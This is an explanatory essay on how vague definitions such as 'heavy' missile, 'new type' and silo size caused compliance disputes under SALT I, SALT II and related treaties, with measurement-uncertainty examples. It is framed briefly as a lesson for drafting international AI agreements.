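# Disputed definitions in US–Soviet arms treaties and their lessons for AI agreements

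## What did the treaties limit, and where were their terms defined?

Between 1972 and 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed four agreements that limited nuclear missiles or the defences against them. Each side later questioned the other's compliance, and several of the longest disputes were about what a term meant, such as whether a missile was "heavy" or a "new type", or what purpose a radar served. A treaty term has a definitional ambiguity when two parties can read it differently and one reading allows conduct that the other forbids. People who now propose international limits on artificial intelligence have a similar drafting problem. They would limit the computation used to train a model, or what the finished model can do, and rivals would have to apply those terms in the same way.

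### The four agreements

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969 and led to two documents, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which covered offensive weapons, barred both countries from starting to build fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after July 1, 1972, capped the number of launchers on submarines, and banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. It entered into force on October 3, 1972, for five years, as a stopgap while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. For that reason, the State Department (1972) recommended in its letter submitting both texts to the president that both houses of Congress approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, and that only the other document go through the Senate as a treaty.

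That companion was the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, or ABM Treaty, which limited weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. It allowed each side two defended areas with at most 100 interceptor missiles in each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The treaty also restricted large radars, including some built for other purposes, because they could become the basis for a nationwide defence. It had no expiry date, but it ended on June 13, 2002, when the American withdrawal took effect, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks.

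Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, formally the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in Vienna on June 18, 1979. It limited each country to a combined total of 2,400 missile launchers, heavy bombers and air-launched ballistic missiles, falling to 2,250 from 1981, and allowed each one new type of light ICBM. It was to last through 1985. The two governments never exchanged ratifications, so it never entered into force, though both observed its main limits for some years as a political commitment.

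Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987, and it entered into force on June 1, 1988. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary, *INF Treaty*, the treaty required both sides to eliminate their ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and forbade them to produce or flight-test more. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia suspended its own in March, and the United States withdrew on August 2.

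### Why the treaties counted launchers

An ICBM is a land-based ballistic missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres. Its launcher is the silo, vehicle or tube it is fired from. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight is the part of that weight the missile can send toward its target: the warheads, the device that aims and releases them, and any decoys. Throw-weight mattered to military planners because a missile with more of it can carry more or bigger warheads.

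The Interim Agreement and SALT II set their main missile ceilings in launchers. Sidney Graybeal, who had been the American commissioner on the body that discussed compliance, explained why in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He testified that around 1966 American planners shifted from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because launchers were easier to monitor with national technical means, which are each country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. Two years earlier, the Soviet Union had rejected an American proposal to freeze delivery vehicles, which would have required extensive inspection on the ground. The stated Soviet objection was to verification, but Graybeal thought Soviet inferiority in missiles was probably another main reason.

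Both SALT agreements and the ABM Treaty therefore relied on each party using its own technical means to monitor the other from outside. Each party agreed not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal what the other needed to see. The State Department letter gave an attack on the functioning of a satellite in orbit as an example of interference. The INF Treaty was the first of the four to add on-site inspectors.

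Satellites could photograph missile silos, but analysts had to estimate the weight of the missiles inside from their outward dimensions and from telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test and that the other side could try to intercept. The number of launchers was therefore easy to check by satellite, while limits on missile size and payload depended much more on definitions. Even for launchers, the State Department could only estimate the Soviet ICBM total in 1972, at about 1,618 built or under construction. It listed 1,054 operational ICBM launchers for the United States. SALT II came with a data base that both governments had agreed on.

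### Four layers of text

The 1972 definitions were spread across several kinds of text that did not all have the same force. The rule on missile silo size shows how these texts fit together.

Article IV of the *Interim Agreement* allowed each side to modernize and replace its missiles and launchers, but set no numerical limit on the size of rebuilt silos. An agreed statement, which the heads of both delegations initialled on the day of signature, added that silo dimensions would not be "significantly increased". In a common understanding, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, stated that this meant an increase of no more than 10 to 15 percent, and his counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that the Soviet side understood it the same way.

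That still left unclear whether the 15 percent applied to a silo's diameter, its depth, or both. A silo 15 percent wider has about 32 percent more volume (1.15² ≈ 1.32); one that is also 15 percent deeper has about 52 percent more (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). SALT II replaced the old rule with a 32 percent limit on the growth of a silo's internal volume, regardless of which dimensions changed.

Unilateral statements ranked lowest, and most of them covered points on which negotiation had failed. The Americans wanted the Interim Agreement to ban mobile ICBM launchers. On May 20, 1972, they withdrew the proposal and announced instead that they would consider deployment of such launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. Semenov made a similar statement for the Soviet side about submarines, declaring that if America's NATO allies enlarged their missile-submarine fleets beyond the boats already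 in service or under construction, the Soviet Union could enlarge its own to match. Smith rejected this reasoning, and did so again when Semenov repeated the statement two days later. Another American statement gave Washington's own definition of a "heavy" missile, which became important when the Soviet Union deployed the missile known in the West as the SS-19.

A common understanding binds more firmly than a unilateral statement, but it covers only what the other side accepts in its reply. In April 1972 the American delegation named White Sands, Kwajalein Atoll and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan as the existing test ranges for missile defences. The Soviet delegation answered that both sides understood what a test range was and that national means could identify the current ones, but it did not confirm the list. The official collection for the ABM Treaty, *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings,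 and Unilateral Statements* (1972), nonetheless lists the exchange as a common understanding.

The 1979 SALT II treaty was more tidily drafted than the 1972 agreement. It attached its agreed statements and common understandings to numbered articles, and both governments undertook all of them jointly. The 1972 articles had used the term ICBM without defining it. An agreed statement defined it as a missile with a range greater than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the mainland United States and the northwestern edge of the Soviet mainland. SALT II moved that definition into Article II and specified the distance as 5,500 kilometres.

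Throw-weight was harder to define, and its meaning in SALT II was spread across three texts. Article II used the term to separate heavy missiles from light ones, an agreed statement listed what the weight included, and a common understanding explained "other appropriate devices", one of the items on that list. Some of those devices counted only if they could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to a warhead's speed. The INF Treaty put its main definitions in Article II and supplemented them with a memorandum of technical data on the missiles concerned.

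### How treaty law reads an unclear term

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out international law's general method for interpreting treaties. Under Article 31, a reader interprets a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble and annexes, any agreement that all the parties made in connection with the treaty, and any document by one party that the others accepted as related to it. The reader also considers later agreements about meaning, and later practice that shows such an agreement. Under Article 32, the reader may use the negotiating record to confirm the resulting interpretation, or to settle the meaning if Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or obscure or leads to a plainly unreasonable result.

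The Convention did not formally govern any of the four agreements. It entered into force on January 27, 1980, its Article 4 excludes treaties that states concluded before the Convention bound them, and the United States has never ratified it. But Article 4 also preserves any rule that binds states independently of the Convention, and Aceris Law, a law firm that publishes guides to treaty interpretation, notes that lawyers regard the interpretive rules as customary law. The rules are therefore a fair test of the arguments that the United States and the Soviet Union made.

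Under that test, an agreed statement counts as context, and so does a common understanding to the extent that both sides confirmed it. A unilateral statement that the other side declined to accept is not context and can be considered only as part of the negotiating record. There it may even hurt the government that made it, because a refused request for a definition is good evidence that the parties never agreed on one. Graybeal reached the same conclusion from experience. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that unilateral interpretations were "not binding and cannot be relied upon to influence the Soviets", and he called the "spirit of the agreement" an American invention.

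Agreed terms were easier to confuse with unilateral American statements in Washington than in Geneva. In its 1972 letter, the State Department reported the agreed limit on silo dimensions and, in the next sentence, the American view of what made a missile heavy. The wording was accurate ("the United States has also made clear"), but a hurried reader could take both for Soviet obligations. Graybeal recalled that when he was commissioner, people on Capitol Hill told him that the SS-19, if not a technical violation, surely violated the agreement as the administration had presented it to Congress. He replied that a presentation to Congress could explain the agreement's language but not change its meaning.

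### The Standing Consultative Commission

No court had the job of applying these rules. Article XIII of the ABM Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission instead, and the Interim Agreement and SALT II assigned their compliance questions to it as well. The two governments set it up formally in December 1972. It met in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner, a deputy and advisers on each side. (The INF Treaty had a separate body, the Special Verification Commission.)

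The commission's mandate covered questions of compliance and also "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The second phrase let a government ask about something odd without alleging a violation, and the other side could then volunteer information. Article XIII did not give the commission power to rule on who was right, so it could resolve a dispute only if both governments were willing. The governments could also use the commission to add to the agreed texts. The State Department expected it to consider agreed interpretations after the treaty was in force, whereas amendments would have to go through ratification. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reports that a commission session in June 1985 produced two new common understandings, one of them on the ABM Treaty.

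The commission worked in private, and its 1973 regulations allowed its proceedings to be published only if both commissioners consented. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the senators that this had made the exchanges "rather candid and direct", but conceded that it fit poorly with the American preference for openness. Graybeal added that the rule did not let either commissioner stop his own government from publishing. Congressional committees received reports of what the commission had settled.

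In 1974 the two sides agreed on procedures that gave each country four months to dismantle old launchers that new submarine launchers were replacing. These procedures were still secret in 1979 at Soviet request. The Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling about 41 launchers. Before the Americans could raise the matter, Soviet officials admitted the delay, said when they would catch up, and promised that no more submarines with replacement launchers would begin sea trials until the work was done. Graybeal called this the only violation he knew of, and the two sides did not argue about what the deadline meant.

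His testimony listed eight issues that the United States had raised in the commission and five that the Soviet Union had raised. He and Buchheim both judged that the commission worked well, but both had run the American side of it. The published transcript also has deletions at several points where a reader would want to check their judgment.

No drafter can write a text that never raises a doubt about its meaning, as the legal commentary *Article 31 General rule of interpretation* observes. In these treaties the trouble came mainly from three kinds of wording:

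- a term that the parties left undefined, such as "heavy" in the Interim Agreement;
- a term that they defined by a quantity one side could not measure for itself, such as the throw-weight of the other side's missile;
- a purpose-based exception, which permits an otherwise forbidden object if it serves a stated purpose, such as the ABM Treaty's allowance for large radars that track objects in space, which the Soviet Union claimed for its radar near Krasnoyarsk.

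## Was the Soviet SS-19 a "heavy" missile?

The Interim Agreement restricted launchers for "heavy" ICBMs but did not define the word. In April 1973, less than a year after the signing, the Soviet Union began flight-testing the SS-19. It was bigger than the SS-11, the light missile it later replaced, and smaller than the SS-9, the Soviet heavy missile of the time. American negotiators had announced in 1972 that they would regard any missile significantly bigger than the SS-11 as heavy, but the Soviet delegation had refused to agree. The United States raised the matter in 1975 and concluded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement. In 1979 it signed a treaty that in effect made the SS-19 the upper limit for a light missile.

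### What the 1972 texts restricted

Article II of the *Interim Agreement* barred both parties from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older ICBMs deployed before 1964, into launchers "for heavy ICBMs of types deployed after that time". On the Soviet side, the older missiles were the SS-7 and SS-8, the main light missile was the SS-11, and the heavy one was the SS-9. The article therefore prohibited the Soviet Union from converting an SS-11 silo to hold the SS-9 or a successor in the same class. Both countries could still replace one light missile with another, and Article IV expressly allowed modernization. How much Article II restrained them in practice depended on how large a new missile could be and still count as light.

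According to a July 1979 State Department report, American negotiators wanted Article II to limit the SS-9 and its successors. They also wanted a quantitative definition of "heavy" that would restrain growth in the SS-11 and its successors. The Soviet delegation maintained throughout the talks that the article did not need an agreed definition. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed the report as an appendix to its hearing.

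Graybeal told the senators that the Americans turned to the size of silos after failing to limit the volume of missiles. This led to the agreed statement against "significantly increased" silo dimensions, which limited increases to 10 to 15 percent. The statement was meant to keep the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and Graybeal thought it succeeded. But it did not solve the problem of a missile between the two in size, and in his view "no one should have dreamed that it solved it".

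That left the American unilateral statement of May 26, 1972, in which the delegation regretted that the Soviet side would not agree on a common definition. The delegation said the United States would treat an ICBM as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service in either country. That missile was the SS-11, whose volume Graybeal put at roughly 70 cubic metres. Unlike the silo rule, the statement gave no percentage for "significantly", so even on the American reading it was unclear whether a missile of 75 or 80 cubic metres would count as heavy.

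The delegation said only that it expected the Soviet side to "give due account" to the American view. It did not say what would follow if Moscow deployed such a missile. It had called the deployment of mobile launchers inconsistent with the agreement's objectives, but it did not say the same about this missile.

The negotiators knew they were leaving this gap in the text. Senator Charles Percy said at the 1979 hearing that the Soviet side had told the Americans during the talks about a planned missile midway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal replied that this had been a conversation between two advisers, not an official Soviet statement, but he agreed that the American side had known that new and probably larger missiles were coming. He thought the Soviet negotiators had refused the definition because they knew the size of the SS-19 and would not sign a text that made it heavy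 or illegal. If he was right, the Soviet side probably would not have accepted a definition strict enough to exclude the SS-19 in 1972.

### How a larger missile fitted the silo

The agreed limit applied to the silo, which is wider than the missile inside it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that engineers replace a missile 2 metres across with one 2.5 metres across in a silo 3 metres across. If the two missiles are the same length, the new one has about 56 percent more volume, and the silo has not changed. If the engineers also deepen the silo by 15 percent and lengthen the missile to match, the new missile has about 80 percent more volume than the original, and the silo is still within the limit.

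American officials described the SS-11 and SS-19 in different units, which makes it hard to say exactly how much larger the SS-19 was. Graybeal gave the SS-11's volume, but the published transcript has a deletion just after Raymond McCrory, who headed the CIA's SALT support staff, mentioned the SS-19's volume. The hearing does include the launch weight (90,000 kilograms) and throw-weight (3,600 kilograms) that Washington used in 1979 for the largest permitted light missile, a limit that both sides had tied to the SS-19. The SS-19 could carry up to six warheads, each aimed at a different target.

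The rule on silos also needed repair because it was unclear which dimensions the 15 percent limit covered. Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told President Gerald Ford that Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, had offered to replace it with one unambiguous limit of 32 percent on the growth of a silo's volume (*National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, 1975). This matches the old rule applied to width alone, since widening a silo by 15 percent increases its volume by about 32 percent.

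The Verification Panel, the group of American agencies that studied SALT questions, found the offer unacceptable as it stood. A limit on volume alone would let the Soviet Union deepen a silo by more than 15 percent, and it had already deepened its silos for the SS-19 and for the SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, by nearly that much. The panel considered a compromise that kept the 15 percent limit on each dimension and added the 32 percent limit on volume. Kissinger explained to Ford that a silo 15 percent deeper could then be only a few percent wider (about 7 percent, since 1.15 × 1.07² ≈ 1.32), and a silo 15 percent wider could not be deeper at all.

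| Change to a silo | Added volume | 15 percent on each dimension (loosest reading of 1972) | American compromise, 1975 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent deeper | 15 percent | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 15 percent wider | 32 percent | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 15 percent deeper and 7 percent wider | 32 percent | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 15 percent deeper and 15 percent wider | 52 percent | allowed | banned | banned |
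| 32 percent deeper | 32 percent | banned | banned | allowed |
| 60 percent deeper and 10 percent narrower | 30 percent | banned | banned | allowed |

James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told Ford that the issue was more political than military. SALT II eventually adopted Gromyko's proposal. Article IV, paragraph 4, limited only the growth in volume, so each party could choose whether to widen a silo or deepen it. This was stricter than the loosest reading of the old rule. It dropped the separate limit on depth that the Americans had wanted to keep, but in exchange both sides got a rule that could be read only one way.

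### Watching the silos

Both governments checked silos from above, so a cover over a silo could raise a compliance question. In early 1977 the United States saw a large net over a test silo that the Soviet Union was converting. According to the State Department report that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed, American officials objected that the net could hide a change in the silo's dimensions. The Soviet side answered that the Interim Agreement did not apply to this activity, and then removed the net.

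The Soviet Union similarly complained about American shelters over Minuteman missile silos. From 1962 to 1972, the United States had used shelters of 300 or 700 square feet to keep out the weather during construction. In 1973 it began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, which covered four to twelve silos at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment, which Article V prohibited. The United States replied that the shelters were there only because of the weather.

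Article V exempted current construction practices, but the large shelters came into use only after the agreement, so the Soviet objection had some merit. Graybeal considered it the only legitimate one of the five Moscow raised. The United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned silo shelters that impeded verification.

The most serious of these questions was about extra silos of a different design that American intelligence found the Soviet Union building at several launch sites. If these were meant for ICBMs, they violated Article I, which banned new launchers. Graybeal ranked this issue above the SS-19. Soviet officials said the silos were hardened launch-control posts for commanding nearby missiles. The two sides discussed this through 1975 and 1976 while the United States collected more intelligence, and in early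 1977 Washington concluded that the explanation was true and closed the case. Better evidence was enough to end the argument because both governments agreed that a silo for firing missiles was a launcher and a control post was not. More evidence about the SS-19's size could not settle whether it was "heavy", because the two governments had not agreed on what that word meant.

### The question in Geneva

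The United States did not raise the SS-19 in the Standing Consultative Commission until a special session in early 1975, nearly two years after the first flight test. Percy asked witnesses at the Senate Foreign Relations Committee why it had taken so long. McCrory answered that analysts needed time after the first tests to estimate the missile's volume with any precision. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed among themselves about how to approach the problem.

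In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification* (1980), Gordon Humphrey, a Republican senator who opposed SALT II, argued that the White House had suppressed intelligence about Soviet compliance. He quoted Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, who had written that Kissinger had ordered key items withheld for more than two months in six cases, and for almost six months in one of them. Even if one of these cases involved the SS-19, it would account for less than a third of the delay. McCrory's and Graybeal's explanations fit the dates better, although both men had worked for the agencies under criticism.

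When the American commissioner did raise the SS-19, he said it was inconsistent with the American unilateral statement. The SALT II delegations were by then negotiating the same line between light and heavy missiles, and Graybeal thought it unwise to bargain over one issue in two places, because "you are likely to buy the same horse twice". The commission soon dropped the subject and left it to those delegations.

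The State Department's 1979 report described the size of the SS-19 as "not a violation" of the Interim Agreement. It said the United States had raised the issue to stress the importance it attached to the distinction between light and heavy missiles. Graybeal agreed that the missile had breached only the unilateral statement. But Buchheim, his successor, claimed in a written answer to Percy that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed the concern. Neither happened with the SS-19. The Soviet Union kept deploying it, and the United States had complained because of what it learned about the missile's size. The issue was resolved because the two governments agreed on a new definition.

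### Violation or circumvention?

Humphrey called the deployment an "obvious circumvention" of Article II. Circumventing a rule means following its wording while defeating its purpose, and the charge has some basis. The United States had wanted Article II to keep Soviet missile forces from growing heavier, and the Soviets put the much larger SS-19 into silos of the permitted size. The article did not restrain them much if it let them replace a light missile with anything smaller than an SS-9.

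But he went further than the record supports. He wrote that the United States had threatened in 1972 to abrogate the agreement over such a missile, but the text of the unilateral statement contains no such threat. He also wrote that Washington accepted the Soviet position immediately and without protest, although by his own account it had questioned the deployment in 1975. And he asserted that the Soviets themselves had always considered the SS-19 a heavy missile. If true, that would be evidence of bad faith, but the agreement would still have lacked a definition of a heavy missile.

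The treaty-law rules described earlier also favour the State Department's conclusion. The ordinary meaning of "heavy" is relative, so a missile between the SS-11 and the SS-9 could count as either light or heavy. The purpose of Article II does not settle the matter either, because the two governments shared only part of it. They agreed to keep the SS-9 class out of silos for lighter missiles, but the United States also wanted to stop light missiles from growing, and the Soviet Union refused. That refusal is in the negotiating record and counts against the American reading. The SS-19 was therefore probably lawful.

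Part of the anger in Congress came from what the Nixon administration had told members in 1972. Graybeal recalled that some of its explanations had given the impression that the unilateral statement, together with other measures, controlled the problem of light and heavy missiles. Humphrey accused it of misleading Congress about what the terms meant. He also pointed out that Kissinger had said several times in May and June 1972 that SALT I was supposed to strengthen trust between the two countries, an aim also stated in the preamble to the Interim Agreement. A senator who had relied on those assurances could reasonably feel deceived by his own government, rather than by the Soviet Union, when the SS-19 appeared.

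### The line in SALT II

The Soviet position changed in the summer of 1975. Just before a meeting with Brezhnev in Helsinki, Kissinger told Ford of a "breakthrough". Moscow now accepted that the new treaty should define a heavy missile, and proposed defining it by what Gromyko called launching weight. The Defense Department preferred throw-weight, but Kissinger thought launch-weight would be much easier to define. He was probably right, since SALT II later needed three separate texts for throw-weight.

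At the National Security Council meeting on July 25, he proposed limiting both launch-weight and throw-weight, with no light missile allowed to weigh more at launch than the SS-19. Schlesinger explained why limiting launch-weight alone was not enough. With better propellants, the Soviet Union could make the SS-19 carry far more without making it any heavier at launch, which he said would leave the United States in a "ludicrous position" over the limits it had negotiated in SALT I. According to American figures from 1979, throw-weight was only 4 percent of launch-weight, so a large increase in payload would hardly change the total.

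Schlesinger thought a limit of 7,000 pounds of throw-weight was the best the United States could get. His deputy, William Clements, pointed out that even this would not prevent the Soviet Union from fitting more powerful warheads of the same weight. Ford remarked that the United States could do the same, and Kissinger said they could not ask Moscow to limit the explosive power of its warheads.

Article II of SALT II classed an ICBM as heavy if either its launch-weight or its throw-weight was greater than that of the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed when the treaty was signed. In practice that missile was the SS-19. Percy described the outcome as American acceptance of the Soviet definition, and he was right about the SS-19, which counted as light. But the treaty also barred later light missiles from being any heavier, which the Interim Agreement had not clearly done.

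The treaty gave no figure in kilograms for either weight. The State Department claimed that the two delegations had agreed on "a clear demarcation" between light and heavy missiles. Humphrey called this claim "absolutely false", because the two sides had no agreed data on the SS-19's launch-weight or throw-weight. The State Department was talking about the definition, while Humphrey was talking about the data needed to apply it. The treaty specified what to measure and which missile to use for comparison, which settled what "heavy" meant. But only the Soviet Union knew how much the SS-19 weighed, so to check a new Soviet missile, the United States had to estimate the weight of two missiles instead of one. In a close case, the two governments could still disagree.

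The United States also needed the missing number to know how large its own new light missile could be. It therefore announced that it would use a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms (about 7,900 pounds), about 13 percent more throw-weight than Schlesinger had hoped for in 1975. The Soviet Union did not respond. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Senator John Glenn complained that the United States was repeating its mistake of 1972 by making another unilateral statement about the size of a missile. McCrory corrected him, saying that the United States had given the figures for its own missile and had not claimed that they described the Soviet one.

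The 1979 statement was more useful than the one from 1972 because it described what the United States itself intended to build. In 1972 the United States had told the Soviet Union what not to build, and got nothing when Moscow refused. If Moscow later objected to the American missile, Graybeal said, the United States could answer that it had announced its figures in advance. Senator Jacob Javits gave another example, an announcement that the United States would go on sharing nuclear information with its European allies under SALT II. If the Soviet Union ratified the treaty after hearing that, it would have a weak case for complaining later.

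None of this made the American figures binding on Soviet missiles. Glenn said that earlier witnesses had treated Soviet silence as a sign that Moscow did not disagree. Graybeal told him that "silence does not mean agreement" and that it left the other side the most freedom to act later. Glenn wanted either Soviet consent to the American understandings or a condition making any breach of them grounds for ending the treaty. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so his proposal went no further.

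Humphrey also had doubts about measurement. American analysts had needed about two years to estimate the SS-19's size with confidence, and that was before the Soviet Union began encrypting missile telemetry on a large scale and the United States lost its listening posts in Iran. He cited reports that American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about 10 percent, while SALT II's rule on new types of missile allowed changes of only 5 percent.

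## Was the Soviet SS-25 a "new type" of missile?

SALT II allowed each country one new type of ICBM and, unlike the Interim Agreement, specified how much a missile had to change before it counted as new. In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing the SS-24, which carried several warheads, and told the United States that this was its permitted new type. In early 1983 it began testing the single-warhead SS-25, and said this was only a modernized SS-13, a missile from the 1960s. The United States answered that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's, when the treaty allowed a difference of 5 percent. If that estimate was even roughly right, the SS-25 was a forbidden second new type. But only the Soviet Union knew what either missile weighed, and it would not disclose the figures.

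### The 5 percent rule

The Carter administration had wanted to ban new types of ICBM. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides agreed to allow one each, as The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) recounts. That let the United States go ahead with its planned MX missile, while the Soviet Union had to choose between a new missile with several warheads and one with a single warhead.

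Article IV, paragraph 9, obliged each party "not to flight-test or deploy new types of ICBMs", meaning types that had not flown by May 1, 1979. It then made an exception: "each Party may flight-test and deploy one new type of light ICBM". (Light meant no heavier than the SS-19.) The definition of a new type is in an agreed statement, which the annotated text of SALT II, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), prints beneath the paragraph. A missile was new if it differed from those already tested in "any one or more" of these respects:

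- the number of stages;
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage;
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, where a common understanding said that "different" meant "a difference in excess of five percent".

The comparison date was fixed, so neither side could make a series of small changes and measure each one against the last. Four successive increases of 5 percent compound to about 22 percent (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22), and SALT II would have counted the result as a new type. A missile more than 5 percent lighter than its predecessor also counted as new, unless the owner had only removed warheads or decoys, along with some of the fuel needed to lift them.

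Humphrey described this as a 5 percent limit on missile volume, but the treaty had no such limit. A missile that is 5 percent longer and 5 percent wider has about 16 percent more volume (1.05³ ≈ 1.16), and it could still count as an existing type if its weights stayed within 5 percent.

The list covered only size, weight and basic construction. A better guidance system, a more powerful warhead of the same weight or a truck-mounted launcher did not make a missile new, although the SS-25's truck-mounted launcher made it harder to attack. A separate, temporary protocol dealt with mobile launchers. Ralph Earle, the last chief American negotiator of SALT II, later told The Washington Post that the restriction was only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that the United States had hoped for.

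The dispute also involved Article IV, paragraph 10, which froze the number of warheads on each existing type of missile at the highest number already tested. An agreed statement added that if an existing missile carried a single warhead and a device to aim it, the warhead could not weigh "less than fifty percent of the throw-weight of that ICBM". The drafters presumably wanted to stop either side from testing a missile with one small warhead and plenty of spare capacity, then adding more warheads later.

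### The case against the SS-25

American officials built their case over several years. A January 1984 report to Congress objected to the weight of the SS-25's warhead and to encrypted telemetry. In October 1985, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger said the Soviet Union was deploying the missile in an "unquestionable violation" of its assurances. A Soviet spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, replied that no deployment had breached SALT II. He did not deny that the missile had been deployed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*.

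Two months later, the White House made the formal finding in *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive dated December 20. The directive cited "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests that the SS-25 was a second new type, and called its deployment a further violation. The United States had raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, but the Soviet Union kept deploying the missile. By June 1986, Weinberger counted 72 deployed.

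The White House also argued that the Soviet Union was in breach even if the SS-25 was an existing type, as Moscow claimed. If the missile was a new type, the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24. If it was an existing type, the rule on single warheads required its warhead to weigh at least half its throw-weight, and by American figures it weighed less.

Both arguments depended on the American estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight. If the SS-13's throw-weight is 100 units and the SS-25's is 150, the SS-25 is a new type, and even if it were not, its warhead would have to weigh at least 75 units. If the SS-25's throw-weight is instead 105, it counts as an existing type and a warhead of 53 units is heavy enough. A lower figure for the SS-25 would therefore have helped Moscow against both charges, while a higher figure for the SS-13 would have helped only against the charge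 that the SS-25 was new.

The 50 percent estimate came from the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied in June 1986 that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. According to The Washington Post, he cited technicalities that the United States rejected.

The treaty's definition left some room for this kind of argument because it counted some devices for aiming and releasing warheads but not others. Two engineers could disagree about which parts of the same equipment on top of a missile to weigh. Counting more parts on the SS-13 and fewer on the SS-25 would narrow the gap between the two missiles.

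Outside the government, the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) dismissed most of the administration's complaints as legal and technical issues at the fringes of the treaties. It was more critical of the Soviets on the SS-25 and encryption, saying they were "obviously trying to exploit treaty loopholes and ambiguities". It appeared about a year after the first SS-25 test and well before the White House announced its finding on throw-weight. A missile 50 percent above its baseline would have broken the 5 percent rule rather than exploited a loophole in it, and the only doubt would have been about the evidence.

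Some American officials distrusted how their own government presented that evidence. One called the public report of December 1985 a "political document" that gave an unbalanced picture, according to *Arms experts fault report* (1985) in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Another said some of the alleged violations might matter militarily.

The executive branch still listed the SS-25 as a violation in a treaty compliance report it sent to Congress in March 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Hafemeister (2005) reviewed that report in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. A physicist who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, he thought the report was poor scholarship that dwelt on violations and neglected what the treaties had achieved. Yet he named the SS-25 among the most clear-cut violations it listed and did not dispute the finding. He did not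 examine the SALT cases in detail, so his review is weak support for the American figures.

### Measuring a difference of 5 percent

Humphrey's doubt about combining a 5 percent rule with a baseline known only to within 10 percent applied directly to this dispute.

Suppose that the old missile's true throw-weight is 100 units and the new one's is 103. The new missile is legal because its throw-weight is only 3 percent greater. But American analysts know the old missile's throw-weight only to within 10 percent, so their estimate could be anywhere from 90 to 110. If they estimate 110, the new missile's throw-weight appears about 6 percent lower than the old one's (103 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.94). If they estimate 90, it appears about 14 percent higher (103 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.14). Both differences exceed the tolerance, so either estimate could lead the analysts to accuse the other side of a violation it had not committed.

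This assumes they can measure the new missile perfectly. If their estimate of its weight could also be wrong by 10 percent, the range is much wider.

| True increase in throw-weight | Apparent change if only the old missile's weight is uncertain | Apparent change if both weights are uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 6 percent lighter to 14 percent heavier | 16 percent lighter to 26 percent heavier |
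| 5 percent | 5 percent lighter to 17 percent heavier | 14 percent lighter to 28 percent heavier |
| 50 percent | 36 to 67 percent heavier | 23 to 83 percent heavier |

To be certain that the actual increase exceeded the treaty's 5 percent limit, an analyst would therefore have to see an apparent increase of more than 17 percent, or more than 28 percent if both weights were uncertain.

These are worst cases, and some errors cancel out. If analysts use the same method for both missiles and it overstates each weight by 10 percent, their estimate of the ratio is still correct. Errors were less likely to cancel out in comparing the SS-25 with the SS-13, because the Americans probably had different kinds of data on the two missiles. The SS-13 dated from the 1960s, and the SS-25's telemetry was heavily encrypted.

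Even so, errors of 10 percent could make a legal increase look as large as 28 percent, but the Americans found 50 percent. For the SS-25 to have been legal, they would have had to underestimate the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimate the SS-25's by about 18 percent each. If they were wrong only about the SS-13, its true throw-weight would have had to be about 43 percent above their estimate (150 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 143). Humphrey's figure of 10 percent was for the volume of missiles, and estimates of throw-weight may have been worse. But Akhromeyev's reply could be right only if the American errors were very large or the equipment was counted differently. The SS-25 was probably a new type, although that conclusion depends on an estimate from one of the parties.

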